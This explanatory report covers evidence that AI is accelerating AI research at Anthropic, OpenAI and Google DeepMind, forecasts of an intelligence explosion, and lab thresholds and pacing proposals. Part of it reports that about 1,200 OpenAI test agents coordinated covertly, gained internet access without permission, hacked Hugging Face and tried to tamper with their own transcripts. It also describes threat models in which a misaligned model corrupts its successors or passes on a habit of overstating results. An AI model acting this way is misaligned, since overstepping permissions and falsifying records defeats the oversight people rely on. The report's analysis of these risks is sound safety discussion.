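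Even with training compute ruled out, compute for experiments could explain the speed-up. A lab that gets more chips can test more ideas even if its researchers work no faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli, who accepts that the speed-up is real, also argues that compute for research and development explains much of it. These explanations overlap with METR's, because Claude increasingly writes the code for Anthropic's extra experiments and reads the results.

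The most dramatic figures come from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reported. That was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because employees gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. If the staff overestimated as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true figure would be about 8 times, but that trial tested much older tools.

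AI probably accounts for a substantial part of Anthropic's speed-up, but the 80% figure is an informed opinion that nobody outside the two organisations can test.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

No other lab has published an outside assessment like METR's, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released some measurements of their own.

OpenAI's estimates show a large change in how researchers work. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models.

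OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each, reaching a record in August, but the company notes that its compute had grown significantly too. It doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as such figures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

OpenAI's capability scores show much less of a change. Progress on its internal version of the ECI has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster, and the figures cover different periods and possibly different models, so they are not evidence of a doubling. OpenAI staff also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist said an agent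 had suggested important ones.

Google DeepMind tracks Gemini's progress with an index of 92 tests. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), another Russian report, the index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, up from 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. In October the company concluded, largely from a survey of 12 senior staff, that AI had not meaningfully accelerated its research as a whole.

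Google's public statements have been bolder. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in late November that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind the company's faster pace, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Google had released several new models since Argon, so the facts may have changed in six weeks, but the interview included no new measurement. xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs don't seem to have published comparable figures.

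Sales are a poor substitute for direct measures of AI progress. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth had.

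### From doubled progress to superintelligence

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Ajeya Cotra is employed at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms now contribute three. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens this to 2 to 3 because AI may not deserve all the credit.
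2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, research effort grows with the square root of labour. To make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce grows about as quickly as before, so AI has to provide more and more uplift just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the uplift must be about 10.
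4. If better models raise the uplift further, progress speeds up again. Extrapolated naively, this leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because large teams waste a lot of effort.

Only the first premise, that progress has doubled, comes from METR. The split between compute and algorithms is an assumption, but changing it has a fairly small effect on the result. If algorithms used to provide two thirds of progress instead of half, they would now have to advance 2.5 times as fast as before instead of 3 times. If they dominate, as Kaplan says, the figure would be lower still.

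The squaring in the second step matters more because it magnifies any error in the original measurement. The table repeats the first two steps for several speed-ups, assuming that AI caused each one entirely. The ranges cover cases where algorithms used to provide between half and two thirds of progress.

| Overall speed-up | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 1.5–1.6 times as fast | 2.1–2.6 |
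| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 (METR's best guess) | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
| 3 (METR's high case) | 4–5 | 16–25 |

On Ord's reading, the required uplift is close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated for Anthropic in the spring. On METR's best guess, it is two to four times as high, so either the uplift grew very quickly over the summer or one of the estimates is wrong.

The Cobb-Douglas function is also an assumption. If labour and compute were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so no uplift could make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, then compute is probably a weaker bottleneck than pessimists feared, or AI also helps labs get more out of each experiment.

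Cotra's guess of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, as Cotra notes. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10, and METR gave the polls very little weight.

The last step is the most speculative. Rodriguez illustrates compounding with a series in which two years' worth of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. That would fit eight years of progress into less than two. But METR has measured only one doubling of the pace, which doesn't show that another will follow. METR does see hints that some growth rates have risen further, and it can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Further acceleration would also have to overcome the problem in Cotra's third step, that ideas get harder to find, which gets worse the faster a lab goes.

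Several researchers have nevertheless changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but says that after the METR report he considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than before. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

### Ahead of AI 2027, or far behind it?

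The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In one of its endings, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario has AI doubling the pace of research in early 2027. Rodriguez and Mowshowitz both point out that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic reached that point a few months ahead of the scenario.

AI looks far behind the scenario's forecast for the length of tasks it can complete. *AI 2027* originally forecast that by late 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam compares this with the labs' internal records and finds that, at 80% success, agents manage tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already partly allows for vague requests and faulty tools. By this comparison, *AI 2027* overestimated real-world task length more than a hundredfold, and estimates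 that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons are 33 to 41 times too high.

The 80% success threshold makes the gap look especially wide. Many failures on short tasks may come from unclear instructions, which a longer horizon wouldn't fix. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon at 50% success is probably around two hours, which is still a tiny fraction of what the scenario predicted.

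The forecast could be early on one measure and late on the other because an assistant can be useful without working alone for months. A researcher who hands over twenty short tasks a day and corrects the failures can get much more done, and METR found that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from this kind of help. *AI 2027* predicted that faster research and far more independent AI would arrive together, but in 2026 the research seems to have sped up first.

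## What could go wrong if AI builds its successors, and what limits exist?

Companies that automate AI research expect large benefits, and Anthropic points to science and healthcare. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, says medical cures and other inventions could arrive years or decades sooner. Safety research could speed up too, and Anthropic's agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem, at least in small models.

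Toby Ord nevertheless thinks recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, for four reasons. They rest on different assumptions, so if one is wrong, the others could still hold.

### Safety work could fall behind

Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up what creates risk more than what reduces it. AI agents can improve algorithms around the clock, but company boards, legislatures and the public still need time to think. Suppose a country takes two years to pass a law on AI. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, the law will arrive after what used to be 20 years of progress.

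Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. They are less worried about cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital and might keep pace.

The argument is weakest for technical safety research, because AI could accelerate that too. In a sample week in July 2026, safety got 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research and development, but 12% of the part that went to AI-driven work, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. So Anthropic's safety researchers seem to rely on AI more than their colleagues do. That is mildly encouraging, though one week is a small sample and a share of computing power doesn't measure results. Automated research has also so far depended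 on having a reliable score, which safety questions tend to lack. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*.

### A flawed model could shape the next one

Ord worries that a single misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could deliberately corrupt all the models after it. If a model writes its successor's training data, training code and safety tests, it could use any of them to do this. People who no longer do this work may also lose the skill to spot the problem.

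An incident in mid-2026 made the worry more concrete. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents working on cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

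This is good evidence that agents can go well beyond their instructions and interfere with the records people use to check on them. It's weaker evidence for Ord's scenario, since the agents were working on a test, not training a later model. To corrupt its successors on purpose, a model would need a goal that persists across many tasks. It would also have to get its changes past human and AI reviewers, and the changes would have to survive all later training.

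A model could pass on a flaw by accident much more easily than on purpose. If it had a bad habit, such as overstating its results, it could write training data that teaches the habit to its successor. A reviewing model with the same habit might miss the problem.

### Less chance to learn from weaker models

Faster progress could also make each new model a bigger jump from the last, leaving society no time to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited one such harm, the Hugging Face hack, as a reason to slow down, and warned that within six to 12 months more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

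But labs partly control the size of the jumps between models, because they could respond to faster progress by releasing models more often. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks in the autumn of 2026. Smaller jumps would help people anticipate problems, but more frequent releases would give them less time to study each model.

Frequent releases don't help if a lab keeps its best models to itself, because it could go through several generations internally and the public would see only the last one.

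### A small lead could become a decisive one

Ord's remaining concern is that the leading lab or country could come to dominate the rest. If a follower stays three months behind the leader while both advance ten times as fast as before, the leader's advantage grows to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one this way, and that rivals who expected this might strike first. Checks and balances within a country could also weaken, because a government that relies on AI needs fewer people to cooperate.

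In the example, though, the follower still reaches every milestone three months after the leader. To dominate, the leader would have to use those three months to stop the follower or to gain something the follower can't copy. That is conceivable with cyberattacks but much harder with anything that needs factories, supply chains or slow experiments. Leaks and imitation would also shrink the lead.

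### The case for preparing early

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argue that once AI can match expert researchers and costs the same to run as today's models, one lab's chips could do the work of at least several million such researchers.

The paper finds the evidence on possible bottlenecks mixed but consistent with an intelligence explosion. Its main calculation uses estimates of $r$, the return to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

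Those assumptions are very uncertain. Other estimates put $r$ close to 1, and the effective value could be much lower depending on how the dispute over experiment compute is resolved. The tenfold figure is better read as a serious possibility than as a forecast, which is roughly how the authors treat it.

But their policy argument doesn't depend on the explosion being likely. Laws, audits and emergency plans take years to set up, and an explosion might take months, so governments that wait for proof would act too late. This is a good argument for cheap preparations, such as collecting data, but a weaker one for strict limits, which could delay cures and invite abuse. They themselves warn that a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

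A paper co-written by Pachocki and Clark asks governments to consider much closer inspection of AI labs, including the two authors' own employers. It first proposes that labs be required to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. According to the paper, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that a company uses only internally or don't specify which figures to report. The paper also suggests limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and ways for data centres to pause particular research jobs.

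### What researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

That doesn't mean 80% of AI researchers think so. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Seven of them had written papers on the subject, eight came through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten came through recommendations and through contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. The interviewers tried to include sceptics, but people who worry about the topic were probably still more likely to say yes.

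Eighteen of them thought automated AI research makes other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that people would adapt too slowly. Six mentioned the concentration of power. Six, including a professor who expected companies to need fewer researchers, worried about people losing their jobs or relevance. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. One PhD student, for example, doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field.

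Incentives and experience may help explain why the two groups disagreed. Lab employees said their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement, and that they had watched earlier predictions about AI's limits fail. Sceptics replied that labs have investors to impress. Another PhD student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks, and a researcher at a frontier lab thought those academics could lose funding. The events of 2026 favour the lab staff's views on coding and running experiments, but the academics' doubts that AI can produce original ideas seem better founded.

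The researchers also disagreed about whether labs would release models that are good at AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep the models internal and a fifth expected public release. The main reasons for keeping them internal were to protect a lead and save scarce chips for research. The main reason for release was that labs have to show investors growing revenue.

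Almost all of them favoured more transparency, but they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A forecaster in the group explained that the more precisely anyone defines such a limit, the less it captures the actual danger.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has tried to set a limit in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in either of two ways.

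One threshold is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. This is close to a literal definition of a model that replaces its developers. Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2 is near this threshold.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
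- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much compute and algorithms 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, a lab gets two such years of progress in one, so effective compute grows $9\times 9=81$-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would usually fall well short of this. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded the policy to clarify that it doesn't measure productivity, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

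On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on anything its current models had done. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that these statements are compatible, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

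Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores reflect how well a lab's research was going months earlier, so a company that waits for them will notice an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that this had already happened to it. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than scores, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

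Anthropic may have been late this time too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it after she read METR's later estimate that progress had doubled.

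Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to examine Claude's behaviour more systematically and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It will publish its progress in risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

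The policy sets a higher standard for the industry as a whole. A developer at this stage should make a strong argument that not even a state or the developer's own chief executive could misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it can't commit to that standard alone, because if a careful lab paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

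The one exception is that if Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make that strong argument. The race is so close that this condition may never be met. The previous version of the policy, replaced in February 2026, had committed Anthropic to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

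### Rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, AI self-improvement reaches the "Critical" level when a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The lower "High" level applies when a model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and requires stronger security.

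OpenAI's top level requires a fivefold speed-up in progress, while Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. A lab could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's, although OpenAI's carries a stricter consequence.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines one capability level for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for AI that can fully automate any Google team working on better AI, at similar cost. For a model that reaches either level, the framework calls for tighter security and, before a launch or a large internal deployment, a review of the safety case. The framework gives no number for "substantially faster", so the company has a lot of room to decide whether the first level applies.

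The companies can rewrite these policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether they have reached a level.

### Proposals to slow the loop

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself, which would be harder to agree on.

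Amodei went further in September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that labs admit permanent outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on progress and eventually seek an agreement with China. He argued that an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support.

The governments that mattered most did not support a slowdown. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

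Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed principles for a US law. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a major model or using it internally. Outside testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

The proposal most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a lab couldn't use a much more capable new model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

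This sets a minimum generation time, and by Ord's theorem a loop with one can't grow to infinity by any fixed date. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which would allow 26. As long as a training run takes months, training time would also limit the pace, but the waits would matter more as training got faster.

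The rule would be easy to weaken, though. A lab could advance in small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable". The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, since a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them better at research. And the wait limits how often a lab can use one model to build the next, but not how much each new model improves on the last.

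Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made the same charge and added that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's plan would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws and leave AI companies liable for harm, all of which weaken the charge of regulatory capture. Le Pogam's concern about the officials, which Chan and colleagues share, is harder to answer.

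Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the broader case for open access in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict licensing of powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations that still had full access, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead of development. If many people can study and use the models, more of them can find flaws and build defences. This argument is a serious reply to Ord's concern about dominance. It is arguably stronger if AI can improve itself recursively, because a lab gains most from models it shares with nobody. But open access does nothing to slow recursive self-improvement, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

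Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a ban or a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing to the frontier to set a good example. Mowshowitz considers the example "woefully inadequate" and thinks the strategy pushes other labs to race as well.

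On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree on little beyond the statement.

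The accusation of racing is hard to dispute, since Anthropic told shareholders that using Claude to build Claude would strengthen its lead. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. But twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.
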